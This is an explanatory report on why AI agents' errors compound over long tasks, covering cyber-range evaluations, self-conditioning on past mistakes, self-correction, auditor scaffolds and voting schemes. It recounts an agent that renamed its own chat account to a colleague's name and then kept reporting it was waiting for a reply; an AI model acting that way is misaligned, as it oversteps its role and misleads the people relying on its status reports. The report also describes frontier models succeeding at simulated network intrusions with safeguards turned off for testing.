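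Results for another model, GLM-5.2, support the same conclusion. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) reports that GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI cautions that step counts can't show whether a model stalls because it lacks the skill for a particular step or because it can't sustain a long plan.

Success rose more abruptly on Zero Energy, a harder exercise that simulates a better-defended network with no deliberately planted weakness. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, while the two newer models succeeded in every completed run. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports 11 completed runs for GPT-6 Astra and 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra. AISI turned off the models'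 cybersecurity safeguards for these tests, so the results don't show what members of the public can do with the models.

Eleven successes in a row are good evidence that a model's true success rate is above about 76%. Even if GPT-5.6 Sol had a one-in-four chance of success and was unlucky, a constant hazard rate would imply that the other model's time horizon is more than four times as long.

Averages over many tasks changed less. Irregular, a company that tests models for cybersecurity risks, compared GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Astra in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. Average success rose from 27% to 59% on one set of multi-stage scenarios. On a second set, it rose from 14% to 63% for easy challenges and from 17% to 39% for hard ones, and neither model solved any of the most difficult ones. The difficulty of Zero Energy seems to have fallen between the two models' abilities. The counts of complete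 runs don't show how close GPT-5.6 Sol came to completing it.

The success rates also can't show any improvement after GPT-6 Astra, because it had already reached 100%, but run time and cost do show one. Constantin reports that GPT-6 Astra's median successful run took 42.6 hours and cost $429, compared with 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

### When a threshold matters

As an agent's step accuracy rises steadily, the agent may become useful gradually or suddenly, depending on the value of partly successful work. An editor can use a draft with three bad paragraphs, so a writing agent becomes more useful a little at a time. But if an agent loses some of a company's records while moving them to a new system, the company may be worse off than before. An agent for that job has little value until it nearly always completes the move correctly.

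The threshold also depends on whether failures have consequences. If attempts are independent, someone who can try 20 times and needs only one success has a 90% chance of getting it once the agent succeeds on 11% of attempts. Someone who gets a single attempt has to wait until the agent succeeds 90% of the time. With a constant hazard rate and a 3.6-month doubling time, the agent's success rate on the same task takes about 16 months to rise from 11% to 90%.

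Attackers may often be in the first position. A full-length attempt at The Last Ones with Claude Opus 4.6 cost AISI about $85, so 20 attempts would cost about $1,700. But the exercise has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. On a well-monitored network, the first failed attempt might alert the defenders and make later attempts less likely to work.

Small tests make the change look more sudden than it is. An agent with a 1% chance of success will fail ten attempts in a row about 90% of the time, so ten attempts usually can't distinguish it from an agent with no chance. Under a constant hazard rate, that agent needs only two doublings of its time horizon to succeed on about a third of its attempts, which would take about seven months at the recent pace. A safety team that waits for a complete success before preparing may have little time left. By counting completed steps,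 it could see earlier that the agent was getting close.

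## When one mistake makes the next more likely

Under the formula pⁿ, an attempt fails at its first mistake. In practice, agents usually carry on, and what they do next depends on what they have already done. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was stored, then copy the code and start a server. The agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner" and sent someone else the question, addressed to Alex. It spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. All 81 wasted turns followed from the same early mistake, so they were not independent errors.

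### Quadratic errors in imitation learning

Robotics researchers studied this problem long before language models could act as agents. In imitation learning, a program learns to act by copying an expert. The simplest method, behaviour cloning, trains the program to predict what the expert did in each recorded situation. Ross and Bagnell showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010) that if the program errs in a fraction ε of the situations the expert meets, it can make as many as T²ε mistakes over T steps, so mistakes can grow with the square of the task's length.

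The reason is that a mistake can lead to situations the expert never recorded. If a driving program drifts towards the edge of the road, its camera shows views that a good driver rarely encounters, so it has no examples of how to steer back. Suppose a program has a 1 in 1,000 chance of slipping at each step, and gets every step wrong after its first slip. It averages about 4.9 mistakes on a 100-step task and 19 on a 200-step task, nearly four times as many. If a slip didn't affect later steps, the averages would be only 0.1 and 0.2. The chance of a flawless run is the same in both cases, 90% for 100 steps and 82% for 200, because it depends only on whether a first slip happens.

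Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) proposed a remedy called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. The program first trains on the expert's runs. It then performs the task itself, and the expert gives the right action for each situation the program reaches, including those its mistakes led to. The program trains again on all the data collected so far, and the cycle repeats.

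Practising on its own mistakes, as in DAgger, helps a program only if it can recover from them. With DAgger, the program's mistakes add at most about uTε to its total penalty, where T is the task length and u is the most that one wrong action can add if the expert takes over afterwards. If the expert could get back on course within a few steps, u is small and the added penalty grows in proportion to T. If one wrong action can spoil everything after it, u can be as large as T, and the growth is quadratic again.

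*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) proved that quadratic growth is avoidable even without DAgger. The older argument bounds the chance that the copy ever departs from the expert by adding up the error rates of all T steps, while this paper bounds that chance directly. Until the copy first departs, it meets the same situations as the expert. If it trains on whole runs with the logarithmic loss, the usual training objective for language models, its chance of ever departing depends on how many runs it learned from, not on how long they were. One departure can spoil at most T steps, so the expected damage grows only in proportion to T. For a task with a single pass-or-fail result, the expected damage doesn't grow with T.

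This result assumes that the expert always does the same thing in the same situation and that the copy can match the expert exactly. It also assumes that every step uses the same learned parameters, as in a language model. With separate parameters for each step, the quadratic growth returns. If the expert acts partly at random and every step earns credit, the number of recorded runs needed can again grow with the square of task length.

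Human writers do not always choose the same next word, and no language model matches them exactly. Rohatgi and Block (2025) proved in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* that when no available model fits the source, any training objective in the style of next-token prediction can produce a model that is worse than the best available one by a factor that grows at least in proportion to length. All these results are worst-case guarantees, so we can't use them to estimate how much more often a real language model errs after a mistake.

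### The running-sum task

Sinha and colleagues measured this in September 2025 with a task that required no planning or outside knowledge. The model received a dictionary that gave each of 100 five-letter words a whole number between −99 and 99. On every turn it got one word, looked up its number, added it to a running total and reported the new total. If the total was 26 and the next word was worth −31, the right answer was −5.

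The models came from Alibaba's Qwen3 and Google's Gemma3 families and had to answer without writing out any reasoning. All except the two smallest, with 4 billion parameters each, were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. Under pⁿ, a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake corresponds to a step accuracy of about 95.5%.

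Models almost never failed when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add two numbers. When they had to add given numbers to a running total, their accuracy declined slowly, and it declined faster when they also had to look up the numbers. Larger models stayed accurate for longer, even though the smaller ones could already do each operation separately.

Accuracy on each turn also fell as the task went on. Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its own previous total, even when that total was wrong. A wrong total therefore counted as one mistake, whereas in Mittal's account-balance task it could make every later step wrong. The falling accuracy shows that the models were making new mistakes more often.

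### Earlier mistakes and long context

As the conversation continues, the context gets longer and contains more of the model's own mistakes. Length alone was a plausible cause of the decline. Earlier studies had found that models can overlook relevant information in the middle of a long prompt, and *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) cites work in which even blank padding lowered performance.

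To separate the two causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones and varied the share that were wrong, starting from zero. They compared accuracy at turn 100, where the context was about equally long in every version. Even when all the earlier answers were correct, accuracy was lower than on the first turn, which is the effect of long context. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers rose. Sinha and colleagues call this further decline self-conditioning.

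Larger models mostly overcame the effect of length but not self-conditioning. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and the largest Qwen3, all with more than 200 billion parameters, were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history had no errors, but their accuracy fell as errors were added. Sinha and colleagues suggest that the drop comes from training models to produce the most likely continuation of a text. After a long list of wrong sums, another wrong sum is a likely continuation, and larger models are better at picking up such patterns.

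Hiding all but the last few turns of the history helped models keep going for longer. This works for a running total, because the latest answer contains everything the model needs, but it would not work for a task that depends on a decision made hours earlier.

### Models that reason before answering

Self-conditioning disappeared in the Qwen3 models when Sinha and colleagues turned reasoning on. The models' accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer in the context was wrong. Reinforcement learning, which rewards correct results, had taught these models to reason before answering. Gemma3 models that were only told to think step by step still did worse after a faulty history.

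One possible explanation is that reinforcement learning makes a model aim for the right answer more than for a likely continuation. Like DAgger, it lets the model practise in situations its own outputs have produced, but with a reward instead of an expert's correction. Another is that the test deleted the reasoning from earlier turns. The models' new reasoning did not refer back to their earlier answers, so they may have worked out each turn afresh.

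In other tasks, however, deleting old reasoning can do harm. In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, Pai and Xian (2026) had gpt-oss-120b compute MD5, a cryptographic hash, through 196 tool calls that each needed exact values from earlier ones. With one provider, the model was right in 21 of the 34 runs that produced an answer, which under pⁿ corresponds to a step accuracy of 99.75%. Another 71 runs gave no answer, though some were development runs that Pai and Xian aborted. When they removed the earlier reasoning from the context, the success rate collapsed.

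Reasoning also let models complete more steps in one reply. Sinha and colleagues gave models many words at once and searched for the longest list they could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without reasoning, even the largest models couldn't manage more than six words. With reasoning, in 2025, GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If step accuracy was constant, GPT-5 made about one mistake in 10,000 steps and Claude 4 Sonnet about one in 2,000. The experiment did not test self-conditioning across turns, because the context contained no earlier answers.

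Sinha and colleagues consider success on their task necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work. The task has only one correct plan, while an agent can often reach a real-world goal in several ways. Their scoring also gives no credit to a model that notices a mistake and corrects it. To look for self-conditioning in more realistic work, they read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks. They judged that about 20% of the failures in GAIA (general research questions), 33% in WebShop (online shopping), and 48% in ALFWorld (household chores in a text game) resembled self-conditioning. These estimates are weak, since an agent may repeat a mistake simply because it doesn't know what else to try.

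### Later evidence from agents

Serval partly repeated the experiment with Qwen3-8B, again without reasoning, on a ledger of 400 records. The model had to number each record, process its contents and flag any code it had seen before. The hazard rate for errors in spotting duplicates rose from 0.19% per step before step 200 to 1.1% afterwards. This rate counts only the first such error in each run, so earlier errors of the same kind cannot have caused the rise. After step 200, the model had more codes to remember and some repeats were much further back.

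The numbering, by contrast, had no errors in 8,000 steps. But when Serval altered the history to make one number ten too high, the model continued from the wrong number in all 20 runs. A reminder of the true number before each message corrected all 20 runs within two steps. The numbering also failed in all 20 runs when Serval inserted irrelevant text before each record. A shorter block listing the codes already seen disrupted the numbering even more, so the length of the inserted text was not the only cause.

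The wrong number persisted because the model kept adding one to it correctly. In self-conditioning, by contrast, the model makes new mistakes. Carried-over errors are common in agents' work. *LongDS-Bench* (2026), a test of long data analyses, classes a turn as a cascade error if it is sound in itself but relies on a wrong earlier result. It attributes 52% of GPT-5.4's failures and 69% of Kimi K2.6's to problems specific to long tasks, and cascade errors were the largest group of these.

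Some evidence suggests that new mistakes cluster too. In *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), models that had to track a changing state made errors on 3.1% of steps that followed a correct step and 8.9% of steps that followed an error. Harder problems could explain some of that difference, since they would produce more errors throughout. *World Model Science* (2026) also reports that agents' errors are correlated in time, but that the resulting cascades stay bounded.

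Lee (2026), in *Capable but Unreliable*, controlled for difficulty by comparing runs of the same model on the same task. Each of 22 models made three attempts at each of 108 tasks in applications such as calendars and online shops. Lee counted a tool as usual for a task if it appeared in more than half of the successful runs. After a call to an unusual tool, the chance that the next call was also unusual was 22.7 percentage points higher, more than double the normal rate. Successful and failed runs looked alike for the first half of the task and then diverged. But an unusual call is not necessarily a mistake, and one deliberate detour may take several calls, so some of this clustering could be harmless.

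Very small models can become more likely to repeat a failed call even after seeing a clear error message. In *Feedback That Backfires* (2026), SmolLM2-360M chose from a fixed set of actions in a code-repair task. After it saw that a call had failed, the probability it gave to that call rose from 9% to 86%. The model has only 360 million parameters, so the result is weak evidence about today's agents.

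Larger agents often recover from their errors. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that used computers and websites, running on models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. The agents recovered from 725 of 1,403 errors, or 52%. Once an agent had recovered from one error in a run, it recovered from 57% of later errors, and from 76% when the later error was of the same type as the earlier one. A repaired mistake therefore doesn't seem to make the next one harder to repair, though the runs with an earlier recovery may also have involved easier tasks.

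The running-sum results suggest that removing mistakes from an agent's history should help, but the running total existed only in the conversation. An agent's mistakes can also leave wrong entries in files and databases. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) stopped agents at 319 points where the agents had saved a wrong value, then had GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 take over.

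With the history unchanged, the new model got 50% of the next few items right. When the researchers rewrote the history to show that the agent had saved the correct value, accuracy fell to 44%, because the stored value was still wrong. A note that pointed out the mistake and gave the correct value raised accuracy to 66%, compared with 51% for a neutral note of equal length. This shows that an accurate record of a mistake can be more useful than a history that hides it. Each new model was continuing another model's work, so the experiment did not test how models respond to their own mistakes.

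### What dependence does to pⁿ

If any mistake makes the whole task fail, self-conditioning doesn't affect the chance of success, because the agent has none of its own mistakes in context until it has already failed. Sinha and colleagues also measure horizons only up to the first mistake. Self-conditioning can therefore explain why accuracy kept falling in runs that had already gone wrong, but not why Qwen3-32B failed to get through 15 turns half the time.

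Clustering can make flawless runs more common for a given average error rate, because it concentrates the mistakes in fewer runs. The error rates in *The Deterministic Horizon* imply an average of about 3.3% per step. At that rate, a 20-step run would be flawless 51% of the time if errors were independent, and 53% of the time with the measured clustering.

When one mistake makes the next more likely, the harm is greater if the first mistake is repairable, because further mistakes make the agent less likely to recover. Wang and colleagues use a simple model in which a run is clean, contaminated by an error or irreversibly failed. In one of their examples, at each step a clean run has a 3% chance of becoming contaminated and a contaminated run has a 5% chance of failing. Without repair, the chance that a surviving run fails at the next step rises from zero at the start to 1.1% after ten steps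 and 2.5% after fifty, because more of the surviving runs are contaminated. Repair slows this rise, and whether self-conditioning keeps escalating depends on how quickly the agent repairs its mistakes.

When a set of tasks includes easier and harder ones, the pooled hazard rate can fall even when the rate rises within every attempt. In this example, half of the tasks are easier and half are harder.

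| Hour of the task | Hazard rate, easier tasks | Hazard rate, harder tasks | Average success by the end of the hour | Pooled hazard rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 50% | 73% | 28% |
| 2 | 6% | 60% | 55% | 25% |
| 3 | 7% | 70% | 45% | 19% |
| 4 | 8% | 80% | 39% | 13% |

The pooled hazard rate falls by more than half because a growing share of the surviving runs are on easier tasks. Hamilton's falling hazard rate across METR's tasks is therefore no evidence against self-conditioning. Zhao's signs of a rising rate within tasks are weak evidence for self-conditioning, since longer context could also produce them.

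Coding agents provide a real example of misleading pooled data. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) compared 19 agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. Across all the problems, failed runs were longer than successful ones, as one might expect if agents struggled to recover from a mistake. But on the 416 problems that some agents solved and others did not, the successful agents took more steps on average. Harder problems led to both longer runs and more failures.

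## How agents find and repair their own mistakes

An agent generally repairs a mistake in four stages: noticing it, locating it, undoing it and checking the result. The agent that renamed its own account "Alex Turner" could have repaired its mistake at almost any point in the 81 turns it spent waiting for a reply. It would have had to notice that something was wrong, trace the silence to a question sent to the wrong person, restore its name and ask the real Alex, and then check that an answer arrived. An agent that got through each stage 85% of the time would repair only 52% of its mistakes.

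A mistake is repairable if the agent can still find and undo it before anyone judges the task, and fatal if the agent never notices it or cannot undo it.

### What can fail at each stage

A crash is easy to notice because the program prints an error message, but a script can leave out a tenth of the records and still run normally. Stricter review helps only up to a point, because it can also reject correct work. Suppose an agent gets ten steps wrong out of 1,000, and its review catches eight of them but also flags 2% of the correct steps. It then flags 28 steps, of which about 20 were right. If the agent changes all 28, it may do more harm than good. The more accurate an agent is, the lower its review's false alarm rate must be for the review to help.

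A mistake is hard to locate when its effects appear much later. A test may fail because the agent wrote a file incorrectly an hour earlier, in a part of the project that now looks finished. One category of the annotated agent failures that Sinha and colleagues read covers agents that correctly noted a failure but blamed the wrong cause, which misdirected their next plans. In one log, an online shopping agent kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results until it had no chance of success.

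Whether an agent can undo a mistake depends mostly on the task. Version control lets a coding agent restore an earlier copy of a file, but an agent can't take back an email that someone has read. The agent must also correct everything that depended on the mistake. If it corrects an exchange rate but not the 40 invoices it calculated with that rate, the invoices are still wrong.

The last stage can fail because the repair breaks something else, or because the check is too weak to detect that the repair didn't work. For example, an agent that misunderstood what a function should do may write a test based on the same misunderstanding, and the incorrect function will then pass.

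### Re-reading without new information

The simplest form of self-correction is to ask a model to look over its answer and improve it. Several early studies reported that this worked. Kamoi and colleagues (2024) reviewed them in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* and found that some had made the problem too easy, for instance by using the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising. This prevented the model from changing right answers to wrong ones, but the correct answers aren't available outside an experiment.

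Kamoi and colleagues found no convincing evidence that prompting alone let models correct themselves, except on tasks unusually well suited to it. These tend to be tasks where checking an answer is much easier than finding it, such as factoring a large number, where the answer can be checked by multiplying the factors. Self-correction worked when models had reliable external feedback or when developers had trained them for it on a large scale.

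In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar and colleagues (2024) trained a model to correct its own answers. The model attempted each problem twice, and the training rewarded it for improving on its first answer. Before the training, a second attempt at a set of competition mathematics problems lowered accuracy from about 53% to 41%, because the model changed more right answers to wrong ones than the reverse. Afterwards, the second attempt raised accuracy from 60% to 64%. Training on recorded corrections had worked less well, partly because the recorded mistakes differed from the ones the model later made, a problem much like the one DAgger addressed in robotics.

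In 2025, Sinha and colleagues tried re-reading on a longer task, keeping a running sum. They told models to check the previous total on every turn and, if necessary, recalculate the whole sum before adding the next number. This helped Gemma3 models at first, when they also wrote out their reasoning. But the checking filled their context sooner, and their accuracy then collapsed more sharply than it did without checking. Qwen3 models that reason before answering hardly benefited. They often failed at the check itself, sometimes by making arithmetic errors while recalculating. On this task, checking a total meant repeating the work that had produced it, so the check was about as error-prone as the original calculation.

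### Feedback from outside the model

A test or an error message gives an agent information that it could not get by re-reading. For example, an agent may overlook a misspelled variable name however often it reads its code, but the program will stop on that line when the agent runs it. The agent can use the error to notice and locate the mistake, then run the program again to check the repair.

Sources of feedback differ in what they cover and how soon they arrive. The proof checker Lean rejects any invalid step in a formal proof, but it can't establish that the formal statement means what the mathematician intended. Tests of a program cover only the cases that someone thought to include. A second model can review almost anything, including a plan or an essay, but it also makes mistakes, possibly the same ones. A test that takes ten seconds catches a fault before the agent builds on it, whereas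 a customer's complaint may come months after the agent has finished.

Agents miss many of their mistakes even when they can see the results of their actions. The agents that Duan and colleagues studied recovered from only about half of their errors, though that figure probably depends on how serious the errors were, since clicking the wrong menu is easier to fix than entering the wrong data. Explicit feedback isn't always enough either. The agents that Pakhomov and colleagues studied still got about a third of the next few items wrong even when they had a note correcting the wrong saved value.

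### Having a separate agent check the work

An agent usually decides for itself whether it has finished. In *LongHorizon-Harness*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out that it does so in the same context where it did the work. If it wrongly concludes that it has saved a file, that conclusion stays in the context and later decisions rely on it. Their scaffold divides the job among a manager, an executor and an auditor.

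The manager keeps a written record of what the task requires, what files exist and what the agents have learned. It can't see or operate the computer. It picks one subtask at a time and states how to tell whether the subtask is complete. The executor starts with a fresh context, does the subtask and writes a short report. The scaffold then discards the rest of the executor's history. The auditor also starts with a fresh context. It reads the report but not the executor's reasoning, and inspects the files, logs or screen for itself. The manager may mark something as complete only if the auditor found evidence that it is.

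Suppose the subtask is to turn a spreadsheet into a chart and save it in a shared folder. The executor reports success, but the auditor finds no chart in the folder. The manager leaves the requirement open and issues a new subtask. The auditor had already checked the work from every earlier round, so the fault is probably in the latest one, which makes it easier to locate.

The design helps less with undoing mistakes. The auditor is only allowed to inspect the work, and if it changes anything, the scaffold rejects its verdict that the task is complete. If the executor has deleted the original spreadsheet, the auditor can record the loss but not reverse it. The manager can reduce this risk by limiting what each subtask may change, or by asking the user before authorising a drastic action.

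Ma and colleagues compared their scaffold with Claude Code, using Alibaba's Qwen 3.7-Plus in both. On WeaveBench, 114 tasks that combine graphical programs with the command line, the model completed 92 tasks with their scaffold and 59 with Claude Code. On the 108 desktop tasks of OSWorld 2.0, it completed nine instead of three. Its success rate on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of difficult command-line tasks, rose from 69.7% to 77.2%. Claude Opus 4.7 also improved, from 20.0% to 34.3% on a subset of OSWorld 2.0.

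On WeaveBench, the average score, which gives credit for unfinished work, rose by 13 percentage points, while the share of tasks fully completed rose by 29. Much of the gain therefore seems to have come from finishing work that was already mostly right, as one would expect from an auditor that lists what is missing. But the scaffold also gives the executor a fresh context for every subtask and makes extra model calls, so these totals don't show how much the audits contributed. The same model filled all three roles, so a separate context and direct inspection can help even when the reviewer is no more capable than the worker.

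### A million steps without an error

An agent can also deal with mistakes by doing each step several times and comparing the answers before acting. It discards wrong answers before they affect anything, so it has nothing to undo. It also doesn't need to work out why an answer is wrong.

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, tested this on the Towers of Hanoi. The puzzle has three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player must move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for D disks takes 2ᴰ − 1 moves, so ten disks need 1,023 moves and twenty need 1,048,575. In earlier tests, leading models that tried to write out the whole solution usually succeeded with up to five or six disks (31 and 63 moves), but their success rate fell to zero with more disks.

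Meyerson and colleagues used a separate call to the model for every move of the twenty-disk puzzle. Each call contained a strategy for solving the puzzle, the current position of the disks and the previous move. The model returned the next move and the resulting position, and both went into the next call. The calls left out the rest of the history, so a growing context couldn't degrade the model's answers, and the model had no list of earlier mistakes to imitate. Its error rate per move stayed roughly constant as the number of disks increased.

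The researchers chose OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that does not reason at length before answering. Its error rate was on the order of one in 1,000, so under the formula pⁿ it would have virtually no chance of getting a million moves right in a row. For each move, the system kept asking the model until one answer had come up three more times than any other. It completed all 1,048,575 moves without an error.

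### Why a small lead is enough

Let k be the lead that an answer needs in order to win. To keep the calculation simple, assume that each vote is right with probability p and that all the wrong votes agree with one another, which is the worst case. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k ahead, and swap every vote. The result is an equally long sequence that ends with the wrong answer k ahead. The first sequence has k more right votes than wrong ones and the second has k more wrong votes than right ones, so the first is (p/(1 − p))^k times as likely. This ratio is the same for every such pair, and therefore

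odds of choosing the right answer = (p / (1 − p))^k

If each vote is right 99% of the time, the odds are 99 to 1 for a single vote. They are 9,801 to 1 with a lead of two and about 970,000 to 1 with a lead of three. The chance of getting all n steps right is

success = (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)^(−n)

A task that is 99 times as long has 99 times as many chances to fail, so each step must be about 99 times less likely to fail. Increasing the lead k by one vote achieves that, so the required k grows only with the logarithm of task length. The table shows the lead needed for a 95% chance of completing the task without a mistake.

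| Steps in the task | Votes right 99% of the time | Votes right 90% of the time | Votes right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 | 5 | 25 |
| 1 million | 4 | 8 | 42 |
| 1 billion | 6 | 11 | 59 |
| 1 trillion | 7 | 14 | 76 |

The number of votes cast is larger than the lead, because right votes have to offset the wrong ones. If each vote is right with probability p, it moves the right answer ahead by p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1, on average, so a lead of k takes about k/(2p − 1) votes. For a million-step task, that is about four votes per step at 99% accuracy and 210 at 60%, so voting can make up for a rather inaccurate model but needs many more votes to do it.

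### What the voting costs

The total number of model calls grows in proportion to n × ln(n), slightly faster than the length of the task, n. Elapsed time grows only in proportion to n if the votes for each step run at the same time. In the twenty-disk run, a lead of three required at least 3.1 million calls. Most calls were among the first three votes on each move, since few moves needed more.

With so many calls, the price per call matters more than a small difference in accuracy. Meyerson and colleagues calculated that some expensive reasoning models would have cost more than GPT-4.1 mini even if they never made a mistake and needed only one vote per move. They estimated that GPT-4.1 mini saved thousands of dollars compared with the other commercial models they considered.

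The error correction is affordable only because voting happens so often. Assigning more moves to each call would reduce the number of voting rounds but cost more overall, because a reply that covers more moves is less likely to be entirely right. Under Meyerson and colleagues' formula, a million-step task at 99% accuracy per move would cost about twice as much with 100 moves per call as with one, and about 17,000 times as much with 1,000.

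### Discarding suspicious replies

When a model replies in the wrong format, developers often write a program to repair the reply and extract the answer. Meyerson and colleagues tried that at first. For the full run, they discarded such replies and asked again, because bad formatting often meant the reasoning had also gone wrong. They treated very long replies the same way. The error rate rose to about 10% once a reply passed roughly 700 tokens, so they set a limit of 750.

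Few replies were that long, so discarding them hardly changed the average error rate. It mattered more for moves where the model tended to repeat the same mistake. If errors had been independent, the first two votes should both have been wrong on no more than one or two of the million moves. Both were wrong much more often when the system accepted long replies and tidied up their formatting. Discarding suspicious replies removed some of these double errors but not all, and one move took 18 rounds to settle.

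### When voting works

The formula assumes that the right answer is more likely than the wrong one at every step. If a model gets a particular step right only 40% of the time and always makes the same mistake otherwise, requiring a lead of three lowers its chance of success on that step to 23%. A larger lead lowers it further.

A few such steps are enough to ruin a long task. If the model favours a wrong answer on one step in a million, a task as long as the twenty-disk puzzle has at least one such step about 65% of the time. More votes from the same model won't help, because it favours the same wrong answer in each vote. Meyerson and colleagues suggest rewording the question between votes or using several different models, so that the same error is less likely to affect every vote.

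The task must also divide into steps that each need only a little information from earlier steps. In the puzzle, the disk positions contain everything relevant about the past. But a programmer changing one part of a large system may need to know why a colleague rejected the obvious design three weeks ago, and it is hard to predict which facts like this to pass on.

Finally, the method requires a plan that someone already knows. Meyerson and colleagues gave the model a strategy that works for any even number of disks, so each call only had to apply it. They acknowledge that a short computer program can also solve the puzzle, but they wanted to test whether language models could carry out a very long plan reliably. The result shows that models can do this, but it doesn't show that they can devise such a plan for a task nobody has solved.

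Plans are harder to vote on because good ones rarely match word for word. Two programmers can write different functions that are both correct, but a system that looks for identical answers would count them as disagreeing. Meyerson and colleagues propose using a model to judge whether two answers are equivalent, though its judgments could also be wrong. In an early experiment, they had some agents propose ways to split a problem and others vote on the proposals. They report promising results on multiplying large numbers, but that task has a single right answer and well-known ways to divide the work.

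### Why voting helped less with running sums

Sinha and colleagues had also tried voting, with much less success. On each turn of the running-sum task, they sampled several answers from Gemma3 12B and used the most common one. They took enough samples to match the number of tokens the model would have used to write out its reasoning. Voting only slightly increased the length of the task the model could complete, far less than reasoning did.

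If errors had been independent, voting should have made a large difference. A majority vote among three independent answers would raise a model's accuracy per turn from 95.5% to 99.4%, and the number of turns it has an even chance of completing from about 15 to about 117. The gain was small, which suggests either that the votes shared many of their errors or that the model was often wrong more than half the time.

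Both explanations for voting's weaker results here are plausible. All the votes on a turn followed the same conversation, including its earlier mistakes, so anything that misled one vote could mislead the rest. The model also had to answer immediately, and some sums may have been too hard for it without written working, in which case asking again would tend to produce the same wrong number. In the Towers of Hanoi experiment, by contrast, each call started from a short description of the puzzle, and the model could write a few hundred words before giving its move. Sinha and colleagues note that voting does much better in mathematics and common-sense reasoning, where researchers usually let the model write out separate reasoning for each vote.

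### Work without clear, fast feedback

Voting and auditing both depend on a way to recognise a right answer, or at least to tell when two answers agree. METR designed its standard tasks to be self-contained, with clear criteria that a program can check, so an agent working on them can often run a similar check itself. Much other work has no such criteria. For example, a researcher choosing what to study next may not learn for a year whether the choice was good.

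Automatic checks help in training as well as during the task, because they can score millions of attempts. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress had sped up on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, where correctness is easy to verify. It found no similar acceleration on WeirdML V2, which was run without outside tools, a setup that developers had not focused on in recent training. Epoch AI cautions that it had only about a year of WeirdML V2 data from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change.

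In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues tested models on work that is harder to verify by asking them to design AI evaluations for METR. In another of their tasks, described by Newsroom America, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. These tasks produce no error message when the work is bad, and an evaluation may run perfectly but fail to measure anything that matters.

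METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. The outlet also says that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, which is hard to reconcile with that rating unless a design can meet the bar without being useful. METR researcher Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish.

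OpenAI found a similar gap in the same week. Its models did worse on real tasks its employees had assigned than on METR's original ones. But the original tasks were easier as well as more verifiable, so feedback can't be assumed to explain the whole difference. Poor results on the judgment tasks are also hard to interpret, because a model may write a poor evaluation either because it can't tell that its draft is poor or because it can't think of a better one. To separate the two, researchers could give agents a reviewer's comments on their first drafts and see how much the second drafts improved.

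The methods that worked on the puzzle and the desktop tasks would probably help less with designing an evaluation. Ten models would produce ten different designs, so there would be no matching answers to count. An auditor could confirm that the files exist and the code runs, but it would need good judgment of its own to tell whether the evaluation was worth having.

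## When repair makes success independent of task length

Repair doesn't have to be perfect to help with a long task. If an agent fixes its mistakes faster than it makes them, they shouldn't pile up. Whether it can then finish tasks of any length, making its time horizon infinite, depends on what a mistake can do before the agent repairs it. Three small models illustrate this. Their rates are round numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, not estimates for any real agent, and all are per hour of task length.

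### When some errors are fatal

Suppose that a run is either free of errors, carrying an error that the agent can still repair, or ruined. An error-free run picks up an error at rate e. The agent repairs errors at rate r, but an unrepaired error becomes fatal at rate f, for example because the agent sends out a wrong invoice before it spots the mistake. Repair and ruin are in a race, and ruin wins with probability f/(r + f). If the agent spends little of the task with an error outstanding, fatal errors arrive at a nearly constant rate of ef/(r + f), and the 50% horizon is

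H ≈ 0.69(r + f) / (ef)

With e at 0.1, the agent makes about one error every ten hours. If r is 9 and f is 1, it repairs nine out of ten errors in time, and its horizon is 69 hours. If every error were immediately fatal, the horizon would be 6.9 hours. Repair makes the horizon ten times as long, but the horizon is still finite, even though the agent repairs errors 90 times as fast as it makes them.

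Wang and colleagues' clean, contaminated and failed runs follow the same model, with steps instead of hours. In their example, a 25% chance of repairing a contaminated run at each step raises the chance of ending a 100-step task without errors from about 5% to about 60%. But on a 1,000-step task, that chance would still be less than 1%.

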